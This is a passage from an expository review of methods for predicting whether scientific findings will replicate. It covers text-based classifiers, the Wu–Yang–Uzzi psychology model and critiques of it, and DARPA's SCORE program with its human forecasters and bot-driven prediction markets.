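Much less is known about such predictors in biomedicine, where there are few replication outcomes to learn from. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* had significance tests for 112 original effects, all from a small number of papers. The Cochrane calculation doesn't need replication outcomes, but van Zwet and Goodman did not test it against any. Fanelli, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, scored 60 Brazilian experiments by how much information the result gave relative to the complexity of the protocol. The scores correlated with researchers' forecasts of which experiments would replicate, but the replication outcomes were not yet available. They caution that features which predict replication in the social sciences may not do so elsewhere. *Centralized scientific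 communities are less likely to generate replicable results* used high-throughput experiments, which test many combinations at once, in place of replications to check 51,292 published claims about drugs and genes. Claims from centralised communities were less likely to agree with the experimental data. This is a looser check than a replication, because the high-throughput experiments were not designed to repeat the original studies.

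### Design, result and presentation

The features in these models describe three different things, and authors can change them in different ways.

| What the feature describes | Examples | How authors can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sample size, main effect or interaction, payment of participants | Run a different study |
| Result | P-value, effect size, post-hoc power | Run a better study, choose a more obvious effect, or try more analyses |
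| Paper or authors | Length, citations, number and seniority of authors | Rewrite the paper or change the author list |

The same sorting works for longer lists, such as the 41 features in a Penn State system built for SCORE.

Changing a study's design can make its finding more likely to replicate. Doubling the sample, for instance, lowers the share of significant findings that are due to chance and reduces the exaggeration of effect sizes. Cutting ten pages from the paper does neither, but Altmejd and colleagues expect that authors might do it if the score mattered.

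The p-value is harder to judge because it falls when the study is larger, when the true effect is stronger, and when the authors search through more analyses. It is unavailable until the study is finished, so a predictor that relies on it can't score a research plan. The three features that the random forest used most all describe the result, so its score depends heavily on numbers that both careful work and selective reporting can improve.

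## Predictors that read the text of papers

Someone had to read each paper and record its sample size, its p-value and many other facts before Altmejd and colleagues' random forest could score it. A text predictor instead converts the words of a paper into numbers and learns which numbers are associated with successful replication, so it can score thousands of papers without human coders. The best-known text predictors don't use the reported statistics.

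### From words to a score

One way to convert a paper into numbers is to count its words. Raw counts are highest for words like "the", which appear in every paper, so developers usually give rare words more weight. In the basic version of this method, called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a word's weight is

count × ln(*N*/*n*),

where *N* is the number of papers in a collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose the paper on the invented quiz experiment belongs to a collection of 1,000.

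| Word | Uses in the paper | Papers containing the word | ln(1,000/*n*) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 300 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| perhaps | 5 | 300 | 1.20 | 6 |
| participants | 40 | 800 | 0.22 | 9 |
| quiz | 60 | 10 | 4.61 | 276 |

TF-IDF gives "quiz" far more weight than the other words, so it mostly captures the paper's topic. It gives little weight to a hedge such as "perhaps" and none to "the".

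TF-IDF treats "quiz" and "test" as unrelated words. Another method, word2vec, gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers, often a hundred or more. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A small neural network learns the vectors by predicting words from their neighbours in a large body of text. The developer then averages the vectors of all the words in a paper to get a single vector for the paper.

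| Word or phrase | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| quiz | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| raised | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| marks | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| might | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| help | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average of "quiz raised marks" | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Average of "quiz might help" | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Here the first number is high for words about school tests and the second is high for hedges. The numbers in real vectors rarely have such a clear meaning.

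Finally, a classifier turns the average into a confidence score. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the average by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant to get a total *t*, and computes 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. If training gives a constant of 0.8 and coefficients of 0 and −4, "quiz raised marks" scores 0.63 and "quiz might help" scores 0.34.

Averaging loses word order. "Quizzes outperformed rereading" and "rereading outperformed quizzes" contradict each other but have the same average, so they get the same score.

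Developers can also combine the two methods by weighting each word's vector by its TF-IDF score before averaging. Topic words like "quiz" then dominate the average instead of frequent words such as "the" and "we". The weighting affects whether a predictor responds more to a paper's topic or to its style.

### A model trained on 96 papers

Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, describe the model whose label Lee criticises. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), an article from the business school where Uzzi teaches, the model first learned word associations from two million scientific abstracts. Yang and colleagues then trained it on the full text of 96 psychology papers, 60% of which had failed to replicate. The abstracts needed no replication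 labels, which helps explain how so few labelled papers could be enough.

*The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019) reports a test set of 317 studies from several disciplines, which was larger than the training set. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 78% across groups of papers, which Yang and colleagues consider comparable to prediction markets. If a group had the same mix of outcomes as the training set, always predicting failure would have been right 60% of the time, so 65% would be a small improvement and 78% a substantial one.

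Yang and colleagues' 2020 model did better when trained on a paper's text than on its reported statistics. Uzzi goes further in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023), calling the numbers "basically uncorrelated with replication". This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gordon and colleagues and of Altmejd and colleagues, who found that p-values clearly helped to predict replication. Perhaps the statistics are informative but the 2020 model used them poorly.

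Uzzi attributes the text's predictive success to doubts that authors reveal without meaning to. A researcher may be unconsciously concerned about an experiment, and the concern "leaks out in their writing". Yang and colleagues could not identify the patterns behind the model's predictions, but found that certain n-grams, or sequences of neighbouring words, correlated with replication.

They also checked for bias and found no evidence that the predictions depended on topic, journal, discipline, persuasive language or novelty words such as "remarkable". According to Kellogg Insight, for some of these checks they added facts such as authors' gender and institutions to the training data, and the predictions barely changed.

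Adding facts in this way is a weak test. If the text already reveals the discipline, a discipline label gives the model no new information, so its predictions will stay the same even if it relies heavily on discipline.

### Scores for 14,126 psychology papers

In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023), the same team enlarged the training set to 388 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. The new version had an AUC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 68%. The team used it to score 14,126 papers published in six leading psychology journals between 2000 and 2019.

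| Papers | Average confidence score |
|---|---|
| All papers | 0.42 |
| Experiments | 0.39 |
| Other studies | 0.50 |
| Personality psychology | 0.55 |
| Organisational psychology | 0.50 |
| Developmental psychology | 0.36 |

Scores were higher for papers whose authors had more publications and citations over their careers. They were lower for papers that attracted media attention, perhaps because surprising results make news. The prestige of the authors' universities and the paper's own citations had no clear relationship to scores. The University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research* reports that average scores rose between 2010 and 2019.

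Wu and colleagues write that experiments "replicate at a significantly lower rate" than other studies, but their evidence is the model's predictions, not 14,126 replications. Even the overall average of 0.42 is not very informative, because classifiers tend to reproduce the base rate of their training data. In a similar collection of 299 studies, 42% of replications succeeded, so a model that had learned only the base rate would probably have given much the same average.

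The low score for experiments is surprising, because random assignment is the best way to establish cause and effect. Uzzi suggests that experiments score low because journals often publish only those that reach statistical significance, and because many use a narrow group of undergraduates. But surveys can have both problems too. Replication projects mostly repeat experiments, so the model also had much less evidence about how often other kinds of study replicate.

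### Duplicate papers and language style

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos obtained the training data and parts of the code from the developers and rebuilt the model in another programming language. This was a reproduction, since they used the same data, although they call it a direct replication. They found 37 duplicates among the 388 entries, and three papers with conflicting labels because one replication had succeeded and another had failed. They removed these entries and trained a simpler version that used only TF-IDF and a random forest.

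| | Original model | Reproduction | Cleaned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 388 | 388 | 348 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 63% | 70% |
| Correlation of score with p-value | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Correlation of score with sample size | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Duplicates matter because one copy of a paper can end up in the training set and the other in the test set, so the model can score well by memorizing the paper. This is a form of data leakage, which can make a predictor look far better than it is. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* reviews papers that claimed complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once the leakage was corrected.

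Duplicates could inflate the replicability model's measured accuracy by a smaller amount. Suppose the 37 duplicates form 37 pairs, and the developers train on a random four-fifths of the entries. About 15% of the test entries then have a copy in the training set. A model that classifies 65% of new papers correctly and has memorized every copied one would appear to be about 70% accurate.

The cleaned version was slightly more accurate than the original, but Mottelson and Kontogiorgos changed other settings too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the duplicates mattered. With fewer than 400 papers, an accuracy of 68% also has a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points. But the cleaning did affect one of the main findings. The average score for developmental psychology, the lowest of the subfields listed above, rose notably. Wu and colleagues had attributed the low score to the difficulty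 of recruiting large samples of children, but at least part of it seems to have come from how they built the model.

Wu and colleagues had pointed out that their model's scores correlated with p-values and sample sizes, even though they had removed those numbers from the text. They took this as a sign that the model had learned something relevant to replication. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos tested whether the scores of their rebuilt model also correlated with 220 common language features. On 100 papers, 75 of the features correlated significantly with the scores, compared with about 11 expected by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, five features remained significant, including the number of named entities (names of people, places, organisations and so on). Its correlation with the score was −0.45, about twice as strong as the correlation for the p-value.

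They conclude that the model learns from language style, which may differ between subfields. Each subfield in the 2023 paper corresponds largely to particular journals, and journals have their own styles and length limits. Differences between subfields' scores could therefore come partly from the journals' requirements.

However, the correlations do not prove that the model relies on irrelevant features. If careful researchers write differently from careless ones, even a perfect replication predictor's scores would correlate with style. The correlation with p-values is also inconclusive, because subfields with stronger results may have their own vocabulary.

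### The dispute over unfamiliar papers

*The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), a letter by the psychologist Molly Crockett and four colleagues, criticises the model on broader grounds. Two of its co-authors explain their objections in a blog post, *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*.

They argue that 388 papers are far too few to train such a model, and that the 14,126 papers the model scored came from very different journals and subfields. Machine-learning models can lose much of their accuracy after even small changes in the data. The training papers were also unusual, because replicators had considered them important enough to repeat, and most came from prestigious journals. If the training papers came disproportionately from certain regions, the model might misjudge papers from elsewhere,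 where authors write differently.

The model may work less well on papers unlike those it was trained on. This is a more serious problem than the size of the training set, since the model predicted replication outcomes better than chance even with 96 papers. The 2015 psychology project supplied many of the available labels, and nearly all its effects came from social and cognitive psychology, so the model had much less basis for scoring papers in clinical, developmental and organisational psychology. Uzzi has recommended it for studies that are especially hard to repeat, such as ten-year studies, but these are probably the least like its training data.

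The critics also warn that authors could easily reword their papers to get a better score, and doubt that text predictors will ever be good enough for important decisions.

The developers answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023), whose subtitle emphasises machine learning's scientific significance and future impact on replicability research. In their blog post, the critics say the reply did not engage with the substance of their letter. They add that Wu and colleagues complained about a "weirdly" chosen citation of a Jim Crow law, when the letter cited Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*, whose subtitle refers to "the New Jim Code".

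The critics are not neutral, since they are judging a reply to their own letter. The blog post acknowledges that the developers have some evidence on transfer, because they trained the model on one subfield and tested it on another. The critics answer that all the papers in this test came from replication projects, so the test can't show how the model performs on papers that no project would have selected. This seems right, but we still don't know how much accuracy the model loses on those papers. Researchers could find out by replicating a random sample of the 14,126 papers and comparing the results with the model's scores.

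### Wording and replication in 299 studies

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, used 299 studies from psychology and behavioural economics to test whether a paper's wording helps predict replication beyond the facts that a human coder could record. They collected an unusually full set of metadata, including 45 topic keywords, facts about the authors, the sample size, effect size and p-value, and details of the replication. They compared predictors that used the metadata, the text or both.

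Their text predictors used two kinds of information, an average of word vectors of 100 numbers each and a set of style measures. The style measures were mostly counts of words from standard lists, such as those for positive emotion or certainty, along with readability and the shape of the narrative. The researchers split the studies at random 10,000 times, each time training on about 80% and testing on the rest.

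| Information used | AUC, text of the replicated study | AUC, text of the whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| Word vectors only | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Style measures only | 0.683 | 0.671 |
| Metadata and all text measures | 0.725 | 0.716 |

The text alone did about as well as the metadata. Yang and colleagues had found that text clearly beats reported statistics, but it had no such advantage over this richer metadata. Using both helped a little, with the full model beating the metadata alone in 70% of the splits when it used the text of the study and 64% when it used the whole article. All 10,000 splits reuse the same 299 studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 10,000 separate tests would be.

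The gain was much larger when Herzenstein and colleagues trained on articles published before 2012 and tested on 63 later studies. The AUC was 0.82 with the study text and 0.67 without it. This suggests that the link between wording and replication lasted for some years, but a single test on 63 studies could easily exaggerate the gain.

They also looked at which kinds of wording went with success or failure, after controlling for the metadata.

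| More common in studies that replicated | More common in studies that failed to replicate |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers ("each", "more") | Positive words ("strong", "important") |
| Prepositions ("in", "of") | Words about the future or expectations ("may", "predicted") |
| Words of certainty ("all", "total") | "We", "our" and "they" |
| Longer sentences | A story-like build-up and resolution of conflict |

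Herzenstein and colleagues' explanation resembles Uzzi's. They suggest that authors knowingly or unknowingly express how much they trust a result. Those with a solid finding describe it confidently and in detail, while those with a weaker one write more vaguely and try harder to persuade. The researchers stress that this need not involve lying. They add that the story-like pattern may instead be typical of research that starts from a theory and sets out to confirm it, whatever the authors privately believe.

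The evidence for individual features is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain. Only seven of roughly 60 measures were significant at the 5% level when tested one at a time, and chance would produce about three. The result for persuasive writing also conflicts with the earlier check by Yang and colleagues, who found no sign that persuasion words affected their model.

Some of the features may reflect a study's topic or design. One of the seven significant measures counts words about feeling, and its most frequent words include "hand" and "weight", so it could be significant only because experiments on bodily sensations replicate less often. The word "each" may be common in studies that measure every participant many times. Such studies can be more precise than their sample size suggests, so "each" could indicate a strength of the design that is absent from the metadata.

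To rule out differences between authors and topics, Herzenstein and colleagues compared studies from the same article. Six articles contained both a study that replicated and one that did not. Of 62 text features, 26 differed between the paired studies by more than 0.3 standard deviations. With only six pairs, about half the features would pass this threshold even if there were no real differences, so this result is no better than chance. The direction of the differences is slightly better evidence, since 20 of the 26 matched the main analysis. But the studies that replicated also had lower p-values and larger effects, which gave their authors good reason to sound confident even if they had no private hunch that the results would replicate.

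### Separating style from substance

Word vectors predict replication with an AUC about 0.20 above guessing, but adding all the text measures to the metadata raises the AUC by only 0.03. This suggests that most of the predictive information in the wording overlaps with facts that a coder could record. The remaining 0.03 could come from style, from details of the design that nobody coded, or from chance.

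Some of that overlap reflects the topic of the research rather than its quality. In the 2015 project, a predictor that used only whether an effect came from social or cognitive psychology would have had an AUC of 0.63. The text predictors have AUCs between about 0.68 and 0.76, so recognising the subfield could account for much of their performance on similar papers.

A text predictor can also depend heavily on style even if style adds little information of its own. If sample sizes are missing from the text, the score can reflect a study's strength only through words that tend to accompany strong studies, so a paper with the same words but a weaker design would get the same score.

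Rewriting the papers would help separate these explanations. An editor could put all 299 studies into one style, keeping every fact about the design and results but removing differences in tone. Researchers would then train and test a new predictor on the rewritten texts. If its AUC stayed near 0.70, the signal would come from the facts or the topic, which researchers could separate by comparing studies on the same topic. If the AUC fell to 0.60 or below, much of the signal would have come from the original wording. With 299 studies, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.03, so a drop of that size should be detectable.

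A drop would not show whether the wording reflected authors' hunches or just the habits of their journals. To find out, researchers would need many more pairs of studies from the same article, because such pairs share authors and a journal. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power would take nearly 90 such articles instead of six.

The opposite edit would keep the wording and change the facts, for instance by increasing the quiz experiment from 40 pupils to 400. This edit would not change the score from Wu and colleagues' model, because they removed sample sizes from the text.

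## The SCORE program's automated systems and human forecasters

Separate teams built the models described so far and mostly tested them on existing replications. SCORE was a more direct test of the idea, in which people and machines would score the same claims and new replications would then show how accurate the scores were.

### What DARPA asked for

When SCORE opened, Social Science Space (2019) reported that DARPA wanted tools that would give research claims "explainable confidence scores" at least as reliable as the best methods based on human experts. Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who proposed SCORE, imagined a kind of credit score for science. He told The New York Times (Zimmer, 2026) that it would separate findings solid enough to base a policy on from those that "might make for a book in the airport".

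The Center for Open Science described the plan when it joined the program:

1. The Center builds a database of published claims.
2. Experts judge about 3,000 of the claims in surveys, panels or prediction markets.
3. Other teams use the database to build algorithms that score the same claims.
4. Hundreds of researchers replicate a sample of the claims, which tests both the experts and the algorithms.

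The Center took its claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields including criminology, education, finance and sociology. Five teams then worked on the scores.

| System | Lead organisation | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | Amentum | Surveys and prediction markets with human traders |
| repliCATS | University of Melbourne | Structured group discussion |
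| Synthetic Markets | Pennsylvania State University | Prediction markets in which programs trade |
| MACROSCORE | University of Southern California | A network of papers, authors and claims |
| A+ | Two Six Technologies | Analysis of a paper's text and argument |

The fourth step was the weak point because only 164 of the 3,900 papers (4%) had completed replications. Many of the claims that people and machines scored therefore have no outcome to compare the scores with.

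### Synthetic Markets

The Penn State team built prediction markets in which simple programs, or bots, trade instead of people. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes the prototype, and Chakravorti and colleagues describe a later version.

1. Software extracts 41 features from a paper and its metadata. The paper becomes a point in a space with 41 dimensions. With only two features, such as sample size and citations, it would be a point on an ordinary chart.
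2. The developers place bots at the points where the training papers lie. Bots at papers that replicated buy only "will replicate" shares, and bots at papers that failed buy only "will not replicate" shares.
3. A new paper arrives as another point. A bot buys shares if the new point lies within a region around its own. The region depends on the current price, so a bot that buys at 0.50 may not buy at 0.60.
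4. Every purchase changes the price according to a fixed formula.
5. When trading closes, the price of a "will replicate" share is the paper's confidence score.

The formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold *y* "will replicate" shares and *n* "will not replicate" shares, the price of a "will replicate" share is

e^(*y*/*b*) ÷ (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

A buyer pays whatever the purchase adds to the quantity

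*b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

The constant *b* is the liquidity, and a larger *b* makes each purchase move the price less. A share pays 1 if its prediction is right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose *b* is 10 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. A bot near the new paper buys four "will replicate" shares. The second formula rises from 6.93 to 9.13, so the bot pays 2.20, and the price rises to 0.60. If the claim replicates, the shares pay 4 and the bot makes a profit of 1.80. If it doesn't, the bot loses the 2.20.

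With *b* set to 20, the same purchase would have moved the price only to 0.55. The score therefore depends partly on a setting the developers choose. This matters less when people trade, because anyone who thinks 0.55 is too low can push the price up by buying more shares. The bots only follow rules fixed in training, so if those rules leave the price too close to 0.50, no trader will correct it.

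The developers train the bots on papers whose replication outcomes they already know. They delete unprofitable bots and keep profitable ones, which produce copies with slightly altered or recombined trading rules. After 50 generations in the prototype, the surviving bots were the ones whose neighbourhoods best matched the outcomes. The system works much like a method that compares a new paper with the most similar old ones, but it also records which bots traded, and this record serves as the explanation DARPA had asked for.

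The explanation can only refer to the 41 features, and most of them say little about how the researchers did the study.

| Type of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliometric | 13 | Citations, self-citations, age of the paper |
| "Semantic" | 10 | How other papers cite this one, funding, subject |
| Statistical | 7 | P-values, number of significant results, sample size |
| Journal | 6 | Journal's citation scores |
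| Authors | 5 | Number of authors, their average publications |

Only one of the seven statistical features, sample size, is clearly part of the study's design. The list omits effect size and whether the claim is an interaction. In the 2022 prototype, every feature described the paper as a whole, so the market could score only the main claim in the abstract.

Rajtmajer and colleagues tested this prototype on 192 papers from five earlier replication projects, using cross-validation. It scored only 68 of them, because its bots don't trade when a new paper is too unlike the ones they trained on. Its accuracy on those 68 was 89%, compared with roughly 70% for other predictors. Random guesses on the other 124 would have brought the overall accuracy down to about 64%. Leaving papers unscored is sensible in a tool for human readers, who can check those papers themselves, but it would be awkward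 in a reward, since an agent in training needs a score for every claim it writes.

### MACROSCORE and A+

MACROSCORE relied on a knowledge graph, a network that stores facts as links between items. The invented quiz experiment might be linked to its sample of 40 pupils, its authors, their other papers and the papers that cite it. MACROSCORE's *Scoring Scientific Research* describes a plan to combine details from the text of articles with co-author networks, citation networks and social media, and to turn them into scores using explainable probabilistic models. In *Assessing scientific research papers with knowledge graphs*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2022) built a similar graph that included sample sizes and effect sizes.

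A graph like this can hold information that no single paper contains, such as how other researchers have used a finding. Jay Pujara, who led the project, hoped that students could use the scores to learn "how to do better research", according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *The reproducibility crisis in science*. That would work only if the scores depended on things students could improve. Learning that a paper scored badly because of its place in a citation network would not teach a student how to run a better study.

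A team led by James Gentile built the A+ system. Gentile also co-wrote *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which describes an early pipeline from the same company. The pipeline takes a paper's PDF and labels each passage by section, such as introduction, methodology or results. A language model then extracts details such as the number of participants, how the researchers paid them and why they excluded some. Separate rules find 25 kinds of statistical tests and values. The software also rates each paragraph for readability, subjectivity and positive or negative tone.

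Finally, the pipeline assembles these details into an "argument structure", a graph that links each study in a paper to its own sample, tests and claims. This addresses a weakness of the Penn State prototype. If a paper reports one study with 24 participants and another with 400, the small sample counts only against the first study.

Gelman and colleagues tested a random forest on 11 psychology studies. It predicted 10 of them correctly, with an AUC of 0.89. We can learn almost nothing about the pipeline from this result, because the forest used only two features, the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size. The result isn't strong evidence for the forest either, because a predictor that is right 70% of the time would get at least 10 of 11 right about one time in nine, and always predicting failure would have got seven right. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that the test set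 was too small to choose between features.

### How people forecast the replications

Replication Markets asked participants for their forecasts in surveys and then let them trade on the outcomes, with rewards for being right. The repliCATS project used group discussion instead. It followed a procedure called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each participant reads about the claim and privately estimates how likely it is to replicate.
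2. The group compares the estimates and discusses the reasons for them.
3. Each participant makes a second private estimate.
4. A formula combines the individual estimates into one confidence score.

The discussion lets participants who spot a flaw tell the others, and because the second round is private, nobody has to agree with the group. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes the project's data, covering 4,000 claims, the participants' written reasons, and 38 formulas for the last step.

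The two projects forecast whether 3,000 papers would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. The table gives the median for each method, with the range in brackets.

| Measure | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) |
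| Accuracy | 73% (68% to 76%) | 68% (59% to 78%) |

The Center for Open Science publicised the top of each accuracy range, 76% and 78%, which is a flattering summary. Its press release also attached the two numbers to the wrong projects. The two best results differ by a single claim, since 76% of 37 replications is 28 correct forecasts and 78% is 29. The ranges presumably come from different ways of combining the individual forecasts. If so, 78% is the accuracy of the formula that happened to do best on these claims, which nobody could have identified in advance. The medians are a fairer guide, though they too have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

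Still, other results suggest that people can forecast replication to some extent. Zimmer reports that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. For surveys, the correlation was 0.26, and its interval included zero. They conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

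Lee's critique of replication predictors gives much lower accuracies for the earlier human forecasts, citing a 2022 review by Nosek and colleagues for figures of 0.52 in prediction markets and 0.48 in surveys. Accuracies that low would be no better than guessing, but these figures are almost certainly correlations. In the 103 findings that Gordon and colleagues pooled, markets were right 73% of the time. If half the claims replicate, and the scores for those that do and those that don't follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.52 corresponds to an accuracy of 73%, and one of 0.48 to 71%. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* also gives correlations above 0.5 for the pooled findings.

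It isn't clear how much expertise helps. In a SCORE study of preprints about COVID-19, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), beginners and more experienced participants judged the same 100 claims. Both groups did somewhat better than chance. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly, and their judgments correlated at 0.48. Perhaps both groups relied mainly on signs that take little training to recognise, such as a small sample or a surprising result. A machine should be able to learn those signs too.

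### How the machines did

The three machine teams had few replication outcomes to train on, but they had human judgments of thousands of claims, so they all designed their systems to predict what the experts would say. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the distribution of the human judgments modestly well but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't.

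These two findings are compatible, because a machine can match a distribution without any information about individual claims. Suppose experts give a third of claims a score near 0.3, a third near 0.5 and a third near 0.8. A machine that assigns the same scores at random matches the distribution perfectly, but its AUC is 0.5.

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compares the program's measures and gives mixed evidence about how well the scores predict replication. The correlations between replication outcomes and the human and machine predictions ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of 0.23. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the highest correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77, close to what the human forecasters achieved, and the median to about 0.63. The lowest corresponds to about 0.44, so at least one set of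 predictions ranked the claims slightly worse than chance. The low values probably belong mostly to the machines.

Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told Zimmer that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive", but that "there might be some there there". This seems fair. The results rule out the system DARPA had asked for, one that reliably matches the experts, but they don't rule out a weak signal.

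### Why earlier accuracy did not carry over

The SCORE result is disappointing because earlier predictors had reported accuracies of about 70% and AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8. At least four differences between SCORE and the earlier work could explain the weaker result.

The most obvious difference is the training target. Altmejd and colleagues trained their model on replication outcomes, while the SCORE systems learned to imitate people who were themselves often wrong. The systems' errors in imitating the experts were added to the experts' own errors. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between the experts' scores and the outcomes. Suppose a machine's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts' scores and contain no other information about replication. Their correlation with the outcomes is then 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.22, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.63. Even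 a perfect imitation would only equal the experts. This target was a reasonable choice when so few replication outcomes were available, but it made it hard for the systems to beat people.

Small test sets make it hard to tell a weak predictor from a useless one. With 37 claims, the standard error of an AUC near 0.63 is about 0.09, so the machine in this example would often look no better than guessing. A small test can also make a predictor look better than it is, as the one with 10 correct predictions out of 11 probably did. If developers are more likely to publish encouraging results, the early literature will overstate how well the methods work.

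The mix of fields had also changed. Earlier predictors were trained and tested mostly on psychology and economics, and in the 2015 psychology project, subfield alone predicted replication with an AUC of 0.63. This shortcut was of little use in SCORE, where no discipline was consistently more repeatable than the others. Abatayo and colleagues estimate replication rates from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but the education estimate has a confidence interval from 32% to 86%.

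The Penn State prototype scored only a third of the papers it was given, and its 89% accuracy is for those papers. They were the most similar to its training data, so there was little reason to expect the same accuracy on papers from 62 journals.

The target probably doesn't explain most of the poor performance, because systems trained directly on replication outcomes did little better in two later tests. One was the first round of the Center for Open Science's public competition, where the median AUC was 0.53. The other was a later version of the synthetic market.

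### Markets with both people and bots

Chakravorti and colleagues tested whether people could supply what the bots lacked, running their markets on the 30 held-out SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. In April 2023, 97 researchers traded alongside the bots in online markets that ran for 12 hours.

Each researcher had $25 to trade with in each market, and kept the final amount from one market chosen at random. Each bot had $500 so that it wouldn't run out of money during the day. Chakravorti and colleagues tuned the liquidity and the rate at which bots traded so that neither bots nor people would dominate. They also ran every market with bots alone, and the economics, sociology and psychology markets with people alone. The results below are based on the markets' closing prices.

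| Measure | Bots only, 30 claims | Bots and people, 30 claims | People only, 15 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 17 (57%) | 16 (53%) | 9 (60%) |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Brier score | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.244 |

The results don't support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that the hybrid markets "consistently matched or outperformed" both alternatives. The hybrid markets had larger average errors than the bots alone in marketing and education, and much larger errors than the people alone in psychology. With only five claims per field, though, these differences are weak evidence. Over all 30 claims, the hybrid markets ranked the claims slightly better than the bots did but got one more prediction wrong. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.10, so neither method is clearly better than guessing.

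The bots predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, at prices between 0.61 and 0.76, and 17 did. Their Brier score of 0.249 is almost the same as the no-information baseline of 0.25. Reviewers on the preprint review site PREreview, who used language models to help with their review, point out that Chakravorti and colleagues never mention this. The reviewers argue that doing better than these bots is weak evidence for adding people.

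The narrow range of prices also explains why the bots seemed better in some fields than in others. Three of five claims replicated in each field except psychology, where two did. A bot market that always closes near 0.67 has an average error of about 0.47 when three of five claims replicate and 0.53 when two do. The bots therefore had their largest error in psychology, even though it supplied 252 of the 402 training outcomes.

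In this version the bots traded on every claim, while the 2022 prototype had skipped about two-thirds of its papers. Chakravorti and colleagues explain that whether the bots trade on a paper depends on the size of each bot's region. If the regions are too small, new papers are not similar enough for any bot to trade on. If they are too large, every paper counts as similar for every bot, and all papers get much the same price. The developers looked for settings between these extremes, but the narrow range of prices suggests that the regions were still too large, or the liquidity too high, for these claims.

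In the hybrid markets, human traders moved prices away from the bots' narrow range, and the markets closed between 0.35 and 0.90. Some of these moves were in the wrong direction, as when traders lowered the prices of two marketing claims to below 0.50 and both claims replicated. In a survey afterwards, most participants said they had traded on their own beliefs about the claims, but some followed price trends and others had no clear strategy. One closing price for the people-only markets conflicts with the prediction listed beside it, so the people may have been right about 10 claims instead of nine.

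This experiment leaves open whether people and machines can help each other, because the bots contributed so little that the traders had almost nothing to combine with their own knowledge. A fairer test would need a few hundred claims and a machine whose scores contained some information the traders lacked.

### How closely measures of credibility are related

SCORE collected other information about its claims, some of which might be used in place of a predictor. For example, a successful reproduction is far easier to obtain than a replication, and it would be a good sign that a claim will replicate if careful researchers produce findings that pass every kind of check.

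Abatayo and colleagues found little support for this. The three correlations between replication, reproduction and robustness were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The one between reproduction and robustness is unreliable because the teams chose claims for the robustness study partly based on whether they had reproduced. Even a correlation of 0.30 is weak, since one measure would account for only 9% of the variation in the other. Other possible signs of credibility were generally less correlated with the three checks, with a median size of 0.08, although the largest correlation was 0.55.

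Education and economics differed in opposite directions on the two checks.

| Field | Estimated replicability | Estimated reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 63% | 25% |
| Economics | 43% | 70% |

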